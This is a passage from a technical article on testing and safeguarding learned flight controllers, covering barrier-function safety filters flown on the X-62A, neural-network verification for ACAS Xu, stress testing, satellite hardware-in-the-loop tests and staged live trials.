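4. It takes the smaller of the two results, called $h_I$.
5. It uses $h_I$ to decide how much of the backup's command to mix in.

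In symbols, with $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ as the predicted state $\theta$ seconds from now,

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(\varphi_b(\theta,x)),\; h_b(\varphi_b(T,x))\right\},$$

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{desired}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

The states with $h_I \ge 0$ form a recoverable set, and $\beta$ controls how close to the edge of that set the backup starts to have a noticeable effect. With an illustrative $\beta = 0.01$ per foot, $\lambda$ is 1 at the limit, 0.37 at 100 feet and 0.007 at 500 feet.

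Those distances refer to the predicted recovery, not the aircraft's present height. An aircraft in level flight 1,000 feet above the floor has $h_I = 1{,}000$ if the backup holds altitude, and the pilot has almost full control. If the same aircraft is diving so steeply that its recovery would bottom out 100 feet above the floor, $h_I$ is 100. If the pilot then commands 0.5 g and the backup commands 2 g, the aircraft gets about 1.05 g.

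A mixture of two sensible commands can be a bad one: halfway between turning left and turning right is straight ahead. The proof of safety doesn't require every mixture to be good, though. If a mixture takes the aircraft towards the limit, $h_I$ falls and $\lambda$ rises, until the backup has complete control at the limit. The proof assumes this happens continuously, so a real system that updates in steps needs some margin, just as the braking switch did.

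For the aircraft, the backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes it away from a boundary without crossing an altitude floor or ceiling. A level turn at bank angle $\phi$ needs a load factor of $1/\cos\phi$ and has a radius of $V^2/(g\tan\phi)$. At 60 degrees of bank and 200 metres per second, the load is 2 g and the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. Singletary and colleagues tuned the turn using simulation and pilots' comments on how it felt.

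The prediction uses a very simple model that treats the aircraft as a point always travelling in the direction of its nose, assumes no wind, and has roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag. The filter's commands went through an existing interface on the aircraft, and the aircraft's lower-level software converted them into control surface movements.

### The flights of September 2024

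The team tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force also uses to fly learned agents. The aircraft made five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering 14 test points, and on many of them the pilot tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a control-barrier-function method on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

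In the load-factor test, a clamp held the command between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. The measured load factor still overshot the limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the lag the model assumes. The team could have set the clamp lower or used a better model of the response. The overshoot is harmless if 4 g is a comfort limit, but a structural limit would need extra margin.

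The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to fly through the ceiling and later the floor, but the aircraft stayed between them. The value of $\lambda$ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and $\lambda$ fell quickly whenever the pilot steered away from a limit.

The next test used a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. The aircraft flew straight at the boundary, and the filter gradually banked it until it was flying alongside. For about the next 25 seconds, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards the forbidden side, but the filter held $\lambda$ close to 1 and the aircraft barely rolled.

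The team then combined the limits. In one test, the pilot approached the geofence while descending towards the floor, and the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just inside the 4 g limit. The pilot flew away, regained control, then turned back for a second attempt with the nose down. The aircraft again stayed out of the forbidden airspace and above the floor, and when the pilot pulled up sharply, the filter capped the command at 4 g. In another test, the pilot kept trying for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed within the position and altitude limits throughout, but again slightly overshot the load factor limit at times.

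The method had less success with smoothness. While the pilot was pushing against the floor, the aircraft bounced gently for almost a minute as $\lambda$ rose and fell. Giving the backup more control near the limit, or making its manoeuvre more aggressive, would reduce the bouncing. The team did neither because it wanted the pilot to keep adequate control there. The filter also began intervening rather far from the floor. At the geofence, a bank angle that depended on distance might have made the turn more gradual.

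More seriously, the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The filter didn't control airspeed or limit angle of attack, so nothing in it prevented this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. A filter enforces only the limits that engineers include in $h$, so an aircraft can stay within all of them and still become unsafe in another way.

Fourteen successful test points are good evidence that blending works on a real fighter despite the crude model, but they are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

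### From a pilot to a network

A human pilot flew all of these tests, so they do not show that Guardrails works with a learned controller. Much of the result should still carry over, because the formula does not depend on who or what produced the command, and the load-factor overshoots and model errors are properties of the aircraft. A pilot trying to break the limits is probably also a harsher test than a network trying to complete a mission.

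A learned controller responds to being corrected differently from a pilot. A pilot can feel the filter intervene, understand why, and ease off or disconnect it. A frozen network may keep issuing the same command, or react to the unfamiliar motion by alternating between extremes. The bouncing at the floor was mild with a person flying, but a network issuing dozens of commands a second could make it worse. In April 2026 the US Air Force Test Pilot School put a third-party autonomous agent on the X-62 and tested safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Those rules may or may not use blending.

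Evidence about filtered networks comes mostly from simulation and is mixed. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a drone flying through narrow mazes. When the researchers added the filter only after training, the drone stopped partway without hitting anything. The network had never learned what to do when something else changed its commands. A network trained with the filter active completed the route, but it still commanded forward acceleration before a left turn where the filter had to slow the drone down. Training with a filter can therefore produce a network that relies on it, and engineers should test such a network in simulation with the filter off to find out how much.

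Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a filter that hardly helped. They simulated about 65 delivery drones on crossing routes. Each drone had a network, trained on accurate satellite positions, that chose every second whether to slow down, hold speed or speed up. The researchers then corrupted the positions by up to 60 metres in the most misleading direction and compared two remedies. Both first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the corrupted data. One applied a control-barrier condition to that situation and overrode the network's choice if necessary. The other gave the network that situation as its input and let it choose.

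Overriding the network made no measurable difference to how often drones came within 100 metres of each other. Correcting its inputs cut the average number of such encounters per simulated episode from 0.24 to 0.02. The filter nearly always had a command available that satisfied the barrier condition. According to Zongo and Wei, the overrides broke up sequences of speed changes that the network had learned for resolving conflicts over many seconds, because the barrier condition covers only the next second.

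This doesn't show that filtering commands is generally a bad idea, because the filter had only three coarse choices, its designers had written $h$ by hand, and the network had never trained with it. The filter also predicted that neighbouring drones would hold their speed, when they were all adjusting it. Correcting the inputs has drawbacks too. It raised the rate of close encounters from 0.02 to 0.08 when the satellite data was accurate, and its safety depends entirely on the network reacting well, whereas a barrier condition can come with a proof that applies as long as its model holds.

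An adaptive controller adds another problem because it may learn from the filter's corrections. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* simulates a filter that keeps an aircraft's roll and pitch within limits. If the learning part doesn't account for the corrections, it adapts as if its own commands had caused the resulting error and strengthens them until its parameters reach their bounds, which may reduce stability. The remedy is to subtract the filter's effect from the error before learning from it. The F-15's floating limiter handled a similar problem more crudely, by stopping the network from learning whenever the limiter was restricting the command.

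### Choosing between them

Hobbs and colleagues advise against any such protection if a simple controller can do the job, since it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack. Otherwise the choice depends mostly on how close to the limits the learned controller has to work. A clamp is enough for limits on the command itself, or on a quantity that follows it closely. A switch suits a plant that should rarely approach its limits and has one dependable escape manoeuvre, particularly if the flight computer is old or the people on board need to recognise the manoeuvre. A filter is worth the extra modelling when the controller has to work near a limit, as in close formation flying.

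Solving for the nearest safe command preserves more of the learned controller's behavior than blending does, but it requires a suitable $h$ and enough computing power. Blending is easier to add to a complicated plant that already has a good backup. Engineers can compare filters by running each with the same learned controller and recording how often the filter intervenes, how much it changes the command and how close to the limit it starts to intervene.

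For a first trial on a dangerous plant, the best arrangement is probably a filter with a switch behind it. The filter corrects the network's ordinary mistakes, and the switch takes over if the filter has no solution, the plant leaves the safe region, or the filter has been correcting the network for too long. The time limit matters because a filter can hold an aircraft alongside a geofence indefinitely while a broken network keeps steering into it. The F-15's limiter had such a timer, and the Have Leash design puts a monitor and a safety pilot behind its filter. The second layer helps less if both layers use the same aircraft model or position sensor, since one error could affect both.

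## Testing on the ground by analysis, simulation and hardware

A fallback limits the harm a learned controller can do, but it is an expensive way to find ordinary bugs, because every intervention on a live plant uses up some of the safety margin. Engineers can find most bugs on the ground first. They generally begin with tests that cover a huge number of situations using a crude model of the plant, and finish with tests that cover a few situations using real equipment. A typical sequence looks like this:

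| Stage | Start when | Move on when | Faults it can find that earlier stages miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal analysis | The weights are frozen and someone has written down properties the network must have | Every property has a proof, or engineers have dealt with the counterexample | Rare inputs that produce a wrong command |
| Simple simulation | A basic model of the plant runs fast enough for thousands of trials | The controller meets its targets and a deliberate search finds no unacceptable failure | Sequences of acceptable commands that end badly |
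| Detailed simulation | Engineers have checked a fuller model against data from the plant | Performance holds up with delays, noise and actuator limits | Trouble between subsystems, such as a saturated actuator |
| Processor in the loop | The controller runs on the flight computer | Commands and timing match the simulation | Late commands, wrong units or formats, overloaded processors |
| Hardware in the loop | Real control boards, sensors or actuators can exchange signals with the simulator | Behaviour stays within bounds set from simulation | Equipment that behaves differently from its model |
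| Physical emulation | A rig can reproduce the motion that matters | The controller tolerates the rig's noise and disturbances | Problems with real images, friction or contact |
| Running alongside the existing controller | The plant can host the software with its outputs disconnected | Engineers have explained every large disagreement | Operating conditions that nobody thought to simulate |

In practice the stages overlap, and engineers who find a fault late send the controller back to an earlier stage. Many teams skip formal analysis because it requires a fairly small network and properties that can be stated precisely.

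### Proving what a network will command

The best-known example of formal analysis involves ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose networks served as an unverified backup in the simulations of F-16s crossing a circle. The networks are compressed from a lookup table. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how designers build such a table. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. A program then works backwards from the moment of collision, averaging over what the other aircraft might do next, and scores every available manoeuvre in every situation.

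Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that even a version of the horizontal table with about 180 times fewer entries exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. To reduce storage, Julian (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained networks to reproduce the scores, penalising some errors more than others to help keep the manoeuvres in the right order. The networks cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

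*Reluplex* (2017) describes a set of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes the distance and direction of the intruder, its relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use.

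Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If engineers knew which units were putting out zero, the network would reduce to a linear formula that standard methods can handle. But there are $2^{300}$ combinations, so a verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without trying them. It does this by calculating with ranges of inputs instead of single ones. Take a network with just two units,

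$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1),$$

and suppose engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation shows only that $y$ lies between −1 and 2. The verifier then splits the range at $x = 1$. Below 1, the second term is zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. Above 1, $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$. The property therefore holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could have shown.

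*Reluplex* applied a verifier of the same name to ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The verifier proved, for instance, that none of the 42 networks covered would report "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tended to repeat their previous advisory. So a counterexample can also mean that the requirement is wrong. One property took about 110 hours of computing and still timed out on four networks.

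Current verifiers can handle much larger networks, including image classifiers, though not always. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 60,000 checks on image classifiers trained to be robust. A leading verifier failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. The competition also included safety certificates for nine control tasks, each with only two to six state variables.

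Verifiers have bugs too. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check, and the organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can verify. Until then, it seems wise to use two independent verifiers for any property that matters. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results.

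### Correct commands that still lead to a collision

Even if a verifier proves that a network always advises a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, the turn may come too late, or a later command may undo it. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the closed loop (the networks together with the motion of both aircraft) in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

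They made the problem as easy as possible for the networks. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft turned immediately when told to, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Under a fixed turn command $c$, the motion over one second is then linear,

$$x_{t+1} = e^{A_c}x_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t = e^{-A_c}x_{t+1},$$

where $x$ holds both aircraft's positions and velocities and $A_c$ describes the turn. This makes it possible to run an encounter backwards exactly:

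1. Divide all the near-collision states, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, into small cells. The first attempt had 1,267,200.
2. Work out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which a network would really have given the command that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active. In that case an ordinary starting position leads to a near collision.

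Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to make step 3 manageable. Each small region of states then needed only one run of a network and no analysis of its layers. When they found a path to a near collision, they replayed it without rounding to see whether the original networks failed too.

The search found near collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two bearings are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale.

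Both sets of results are correct. The proofs in *Reluplex* cover one command at a time, in the situations that its ten properties describe. None of those properties required a sequence of commands to keep the aircraft apart, which is the system's purpose. Earlier simulations measured whether the system reduced collisions overall, and a system can do that while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened.

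Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved the rounded version safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another failure in the original version. The proof has little practical use because the ACAS Xu standards only cover speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Still, it shows how analysis can define an operating envelope, and the guarantee would apply to a controller that rounded its inputs, under the same assumptions about the aircraft.

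With both aircraft at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million random simulations produced about 17 near collisions. When the height difference was shrinking, a batch of that size produced 0.07 on average, so a team that ran one batch would most likely have seen no near collisions.

### Keeping the table for the network's mistakes

If a table of correct answers already exists, engineers can store the entries that the network gets wrong, which Christensen and colleagues call a *safety net*. They find these entries by running the network on the whole table. In operation, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. A less accurate network needs a larger safety net, but the two together still give the correct answer for every entry in the original table.

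They built safety nets for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | about 2.2 million | about 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table on every entry and responds in well under a thousandth of a second, while the update interval is about one second. The horizontal networks were relatively inaccurate given how small their table is, possibly because of the same jump between −180 and 180 degrees that appeared in Bak and Tran's near collision. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle, which don't jump.

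The guarantee covers only the grid of situations in the table. Between grid points, the software uses the nearest one, whereas the original tables interpolate. Other researchers' earlier version of the idea proved agreement over whole regions between grid points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with the aircraft already at the same height. Agreement with the table doesn't show that the table is safe. Bak and Tran analysed the networks and not the table behind them, so a safety net would have prevented the near collisions they found only if compressing the table had caused them.

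The storage savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets with a table of at least 4 GiB for a much fuller version of the system. Their software needs only the best advisory at each grid point. Storing that directly, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than either safety net takes. The case for the method therefore depends on full-size systems, which have up to about 1.2 billion states in each part of the table, and nobody knows yet how many of those states a network would get wrong.

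Most importantly, a safety net needs a complete table of correct answers. No such table exists for a controller trained by reinforcement learning to recover a fighter or fly a drone, and engineers usually choose learning because nobody could calculate one. Most of the evidence for these controllers has to come from simulation.

### Searching a simulator for likely failures

The obvious method is to simulate many random situations and count the failures. For aircraft encounters, researchers drew realistic situations from a statistical model based on nine months of radar tracks across much of the continental United States. The model has to preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. But as Katz and colleagues point out, measuring a near-collision probability of one in a billion requires billions of simulated encounters.

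*Importance sampling* reduces the number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. The estimated failure probability is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if simulation $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the real probability of its conditions and $q(x_i)$ the probability used in the simulator. If the simulator produces strong gusts 100 times too often, each failure in a strong gust counts as a hundredth of a failure. The difficulty is choosing $q$, since engineers have to know roughly where the failures are.

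*Adaptive stress testing* finds them automatically. A second learning program controls the disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, and tries to make the controller fail in the most probable way. With $d_t$ as the disturbance at step $t$, it looks for the sequence that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(d_t), \qquad\text{subject to the plant reaching a failure.}$$

The probability term matters because almost any controller will fail in a severe enough storm. Suppose the learned altitude hold fails after a single gust of five standard deviations, and also after 20 successive gusts of one standard deviation in the same direction. If the gusts are independent and normally distributed, the sum is −12.5 for the single gust and −10 for the series, omitting a constant common to both. The series is therefore about 12 times as likely, although each gust in it is unremarkable. An engineer choosing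 test cases by hand would probably think of the violent gust first.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied adaptive stress testing to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Combining the method with verification tools to choose the disturbance to each image uncovered failures that required more likely disturbances than the failures found by simpler searches. Proving that the network tolerates small changes to one image would not have ruled out these failures, because the errors build up over many images.

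A search that finds no failures is only moderately reassuring, because the program may have missed some. It also can't find a failure caused by a disturbance that the simulator leaves out.

### From the simulator to the flight computer

Hobbs and colleagues took a learned controller through most of these stages and into orbit in the 2026 satellite programme mentioned earlier. The satellite was a 6U CubeSat, about the size of a large shoebox. The network worked in the outer loop, choosing which direction the satellite should point, and the existing attitude control system turned the satellite.

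The team trained the network on a textbook model of the satellite and ran thousands of tests on the same model, including adaptive stress testing. They then tested the network in a more detailed simulation in Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator. These runs needed few resources, so the team could change the network and retest it quickly.

For the *processor-in-the-loop* tests, the network ran on the spacecraft's processor while the Basilisk simulator ran on a separate computer. Basilisk sent measurements in the format of real telemetry, the processor sent back a pointing command, and Basilisk calculated how the satellite would move. Traditional processor tests often play back recorded data, which can show that the software runs and how long it takes, but the recording doesn't change when the controller makes a bad decision.

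The team ran ten of these tests and found two significant problems. One was an error in calculating the pointing commands. The other was that the controller sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, so the team reduced the rate. Neither problem necessarily involved the quality of the network's decisions. A simulation might have revealed the second problem earlier, but only if it included the real timing of both the software and the satellite.

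The eight *hardware-in-the-loop* tests added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, which drove a set of reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a satellite by speeding up or slowing down). The tests checked that the board interpreted the network's commands correctly and that real wheels could carry them out. Hobbs and colleagues don't identify a fault that only these tests found, and they recommend reserving such tests for high-risk scenarios and final designs. They had not yet measured the force the actuators produced or injected sensor or actuator failures, so the tests covered only healthy equipment. On the F-15, by contrast, simulated hardovers led engineers to redesign the fallback.

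The team skipped physical emulation because the network didn't use a camera. For a satellite that docks with another, emulation could be the most important stage. A robot arm might carry a mock satellite through a room in which one metre represents 1,000 metres of space. At that scale, a one-centimetre error in the arm's position represents ten metres in orbit, which is a harsh test of how well the controller copes with noise. Air bearings let a mock satellite rotate with very little friction, and low-friction floors help researchers study contact between two spacecraft.

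### Running without authority

Running the network on the real plant with its outputs disconnected tests it on real sensor data over weeks of ordinary operation, including dropouts, maintenance modes and unusual weather missing from the simulator. It also shows whether the software can run that long without crashing or missing deadlines.

When the learned controller disagrees with the existing one, it may be right, and a network that always agreed would be pointless. To check which command was better, engineers can load the recorded state into the detailed simulator and run each controller forward from there. For example, if the learned altitude hold asks for two degrees more pitch than the four-gain controller during turbulence, the simulation can show whether the extra pitch would have held the height better or started an oscillation.

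This kind of test leaves out the feedback from the network's own commands, so a network can match the existing controller's commands for months and still be unstable when it takes over.

### How closely orbit matched the ground

In orbit, the satellite kept its sensor on the target while the Sun was far enough away, and turned it aside as the Sun approached. The pointing error and the angle to the Sun were close to those in the simple simulation, the processor tests and the hardware tests. The satellite's attitude generally stayed within 5 degrees of the simulated one. The biggest differences came just after large turns, while the satellite was settling.

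This is encouraging, but Hobbs and colleagues made the comparison after the flight, by rerunning the ground tests from the satellite's true starting conditions. They did so because nobody could know the exact starting attitude weeks in advance, and without it even a perfect simulator would give a different path. The simulators therefore reproduced the flight, which is easier than predicting it. A stronger test would be to simulate all plausible starting conditions before launch, record the range of results, and then check whether the flight falls within it.

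The textbook model also matched well, which suggests the task was forgiving. The satellite turned slowly, with almost no outside disturbance, and a conventional controller handled the fast part. Bøhn and colleagues' drone, which had a learned inner loop, did much worse on its first flights than in simulation. A close match on one mission with a slow outer loop is therefore not enough to justify confidence in a fast inner loop.

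The satellite also had *guardrails*, the programme's name for runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrails' performance to a later paper, so it is unclear how much the guardrails contributed to the safe result or whether they intervened unnecessarily.

### A watchdog inside the network

The team also tested a *watchdog* called BetterNet, a program that predicts whether the network is about to perform badly. It monitors the numbers passing between the network's layers, whereas the safety monitors in the earlier sections check the plant or the command. Before the flight, the team used simulations to fit a statistical model that relates these internal numbers to the probability of meeting two requirements: pointing within 30 degrees of the target and staying at least 45 degrees from the Sun. BetterNet also calculates an outlier score, which rises when the situation is unlike the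 simulations.

When the team ran BetterNet on data from the mission, the performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so the watchdog gave nearly six minutes of warning. That would be enough time for an automatic switch, and perhaps for an operator in contact with the satellite. The outlier score stayed low, correctly indicating that the simulations had included similar situations.

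But the network was working as designed when it gave up pointing accuracy to avoid the Sun. Once the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target, no direction satisfies both requirements. A program given the satellite's orbit could predict when this will happen without examining the network's internals. The natural next step is to test whether BetterNet outperforms such a program and whether it can detect a network that is making mistakes. BetterNet also needs an alarm threshold and a false-alarm rate, since a prediction that starts to fall will sometimes recover.

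A watchdog fitted to simulations can miss problems that the simulations don't cover. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty may be badly wrong in conditions unlike its training data, so that the network is confident but mistaken. Their landing system therefore adds a check from outside the network. The system calculates the aircraft's position from the runway corners the network found, and rejects the result if those corners don't fit the runway's known shape.

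### Measuring the simulator's error

Comparing two complete flights, one real and one simulated, can hide errors in the simulator, because a feedback controller corrects for them. An altitude hold will reach the right height in a simulator that gets the elevator's effect wrong by 10%. To measure the model itself, engineers can feed it the recorded state $x_t$ and command $u_t$ from a real test and compare its prediction with what happened next:

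$$r_t = x_{t+1} - \hat f(x_t, u_t),$$

where $\hat f$ is the simulator's model and $r_t$ the error over one step. An error that is always in the same direction points to something missing or wrong, such as the exaggerated propeller force in the drone's simulator. Errors that scatter around zero indicate noise or gusts.

Each kind of error calls for a different correction. If a two-degree increase in pitch consistently produces a climb of 3.1 metres per second instead of the predicted 3.5, engineers should change the model. If the result varies between 3.1 and 3.9 between attempts, they should make the simulator vary by at least that much, so that training and stress testing cover the whole range. If the fallback's monitor uses the same model, they also need to recalculate the fallback's margins so that the monitor doesn't keep relying on the old prediction as the controller improves.

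The developers of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large piloted aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters at safe distances. They used the data to find faults in the system and to update and validate their simulation tools. These flights were far too few to show that the system met its safety target, but they made the results of the much larger number of simulated encounters more believable. Tuning the wider ACAS X system took 15 months, partly because the developers had to rerun the simulated evaluation after each change to the logic.

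Engineers may adjust a simulator until it reproduces the available flights and then wrongly count the match as evidence that the simulator is accurate. To avoid this, they can fit the model to some of the flights and test its predictions on the rest. A programme with only one flight, like the satellite's, has no second flight to test against, so its next flight would test the simulator much better than any further analysis of the first.

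## Trials on a live aircraft or plant

A live trial is the first test in which the learned controller's commands move the real aircraft or plant. Most of the teams described here treated their controllers as unproven, and put much of their effort into making sure that a failure would mean repeating a test rather than losing an aircraft.

### Planning the steps

The first trial belongs where the backup has plenty of room to recover. For the learned altitude hold, that means calm air, empty airspace and at least 1,000 metres of height. A sensible sequence, keeping the 2-degree limit on target pitch, might be:

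| Trial | What is new | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dummy controller commands 2 degrees nose-down, and the pilot disengages it | Several attempts |
| 2 | The network holds height in calm air | 1 minute |
| 3 | The network holds height for longer | 10 minutes |
| 4 | The network changes height by 100 metres | 2 minutes |
| 5 | The network holds height in light turbulence | 10 minutes |

Each trial after the second adds one new difficulty. If the team introduced a height change and turbulence together and the aircraft began to oscillate, they could not tell which had caused it.

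The dummy controller comes first because every later trial relies on disengagement. It also replaces guesses with measurements. Suppose the pilot takes up to ten seconds to react while the aircraft sinks at the worst-case 3.5 metres per second, and the aircraft then loses another 20 metres while the backup levels it off. If the team will accept a total loss of 100 metres, the pilot has to abort when the aircraft is

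$$100 - (10 \times 3.5) - 20 = 45 \text{ m}$$

below its selected height. The team should write this number down before the flight, since it is tempting in the middle of a test to give a struggling controller a few more seconds.

The plan also has to name who can abort. The pilot feels a jolt first, but an engineer watching the data may be the first to see a command creeping towards its limit. Both should be able to call an abort without justifying it, and one named person should operate the switch. After each trial, the team compares the recorded data with the simulator's predictions before flying the next step, because a slowly growing oscillation can stay inside every abort limit.

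*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes how NASA followed much of this procedure with an eight-motor drone. NASA was testing a set of safety monitors rather than a learned controller, but the steps would suit either. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the research computers had no connection to the autopilot and only recorded the commands they would have given. After checking those records, the team connected the computers and flew another 54 times, up to October 2023.

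The drone flew over an empty range with virtual buildings and virtual crowds, so a wrong command couldn't hurt anybody. Each hazard had a threshold and a response that the team had fixed in advance:

| Hazard | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Building or tree | Closer than 50 feet | Hover |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure levels of 6 satellites and 10 metres of position uncertainty | Land immediately |
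| Lost radio link to the pilot | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |

If several hazards occurred at once, an immediate landing took priority over flying to the landing point, and hovering came last. After each intervention the pilot took over, flew past the hazard and restarted the automatic flight, so the team could test several hazards in one flight. Radio-controlled relays could also cut the power to the research computers and their link to the autopilot.

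The team didn't disable motors or the autopilot in flight, because it might have lost the drone. To test the response to a likely loss of control, it gave the software a constant strong wind as an input. This is a reasonable compromise, but the flights didn't test how the system handles a real motor failure.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The best-known live trials of learned controllers used the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the Guardrails tests. They were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In August 2020, a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights on the real aircraft, in December 2022. Four organisations (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) each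 flew its own agents against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The Aviationist reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, including some by agents from a separate Air Force programme for longer-range combat.

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first, but it saved a year or more by going straight to the X-62A. The X-62A was probably the safer place to start, and so consistent with the rule about starting where errors are recoverable, because it already had a pilot on board and an automatic protection system with a long record. The programme manager reported no major problems, but some differences from the simulations.

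The agents could pull g, roll and pitch the aircraft, so they had far more authority than the outer-loop networks in earlier examples. The safety pilot could disengage the agent at any time. A separate set of automatic "safety trips", which The Air Current describes, monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to the safety pilot. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged in 2022 when they upgraded the aircraft's computers to run machine-learning models.

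Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that a trip is disconcerting because the aircraft seems at first to keep getting into more trouble before it slowly recovers. A pilot who had never felt this might take the controls too early, so pilots should rehearse the automatic recovery as well as using their own switch. A pilot's trust in the agent also affects how long the pilot waits before intervening. DARPA's programme studied that trust by measuring pilots' physical responses in L-29 training jets.

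Over the following months, the team flew the agents against a human pilot. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the flights began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and ended with nose-to-nose engagements against a piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

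If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, the gap between them shrank by 1,760 feet every second, and they would close 2,000 feet in little more than a second. Suppose a safety pilot needs two seconds to notice a problem and disengage the agent, and the aircraft needs another second to start turning away. The gap would shrink by 5,280 feet in that time. To keep 2,000 feet of separation, the pilot would have to act at about 7,300 feet, when the approach might still look ordinary. A person can't be the main protection against a collision in these conditions, so the rules of the engagement have to provide the separation and include the abort distance.

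The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They could work this fast because the safety trips don't depend on the experimental software. Gray said that every test in the programme counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

### Safe to test, but not approved for service

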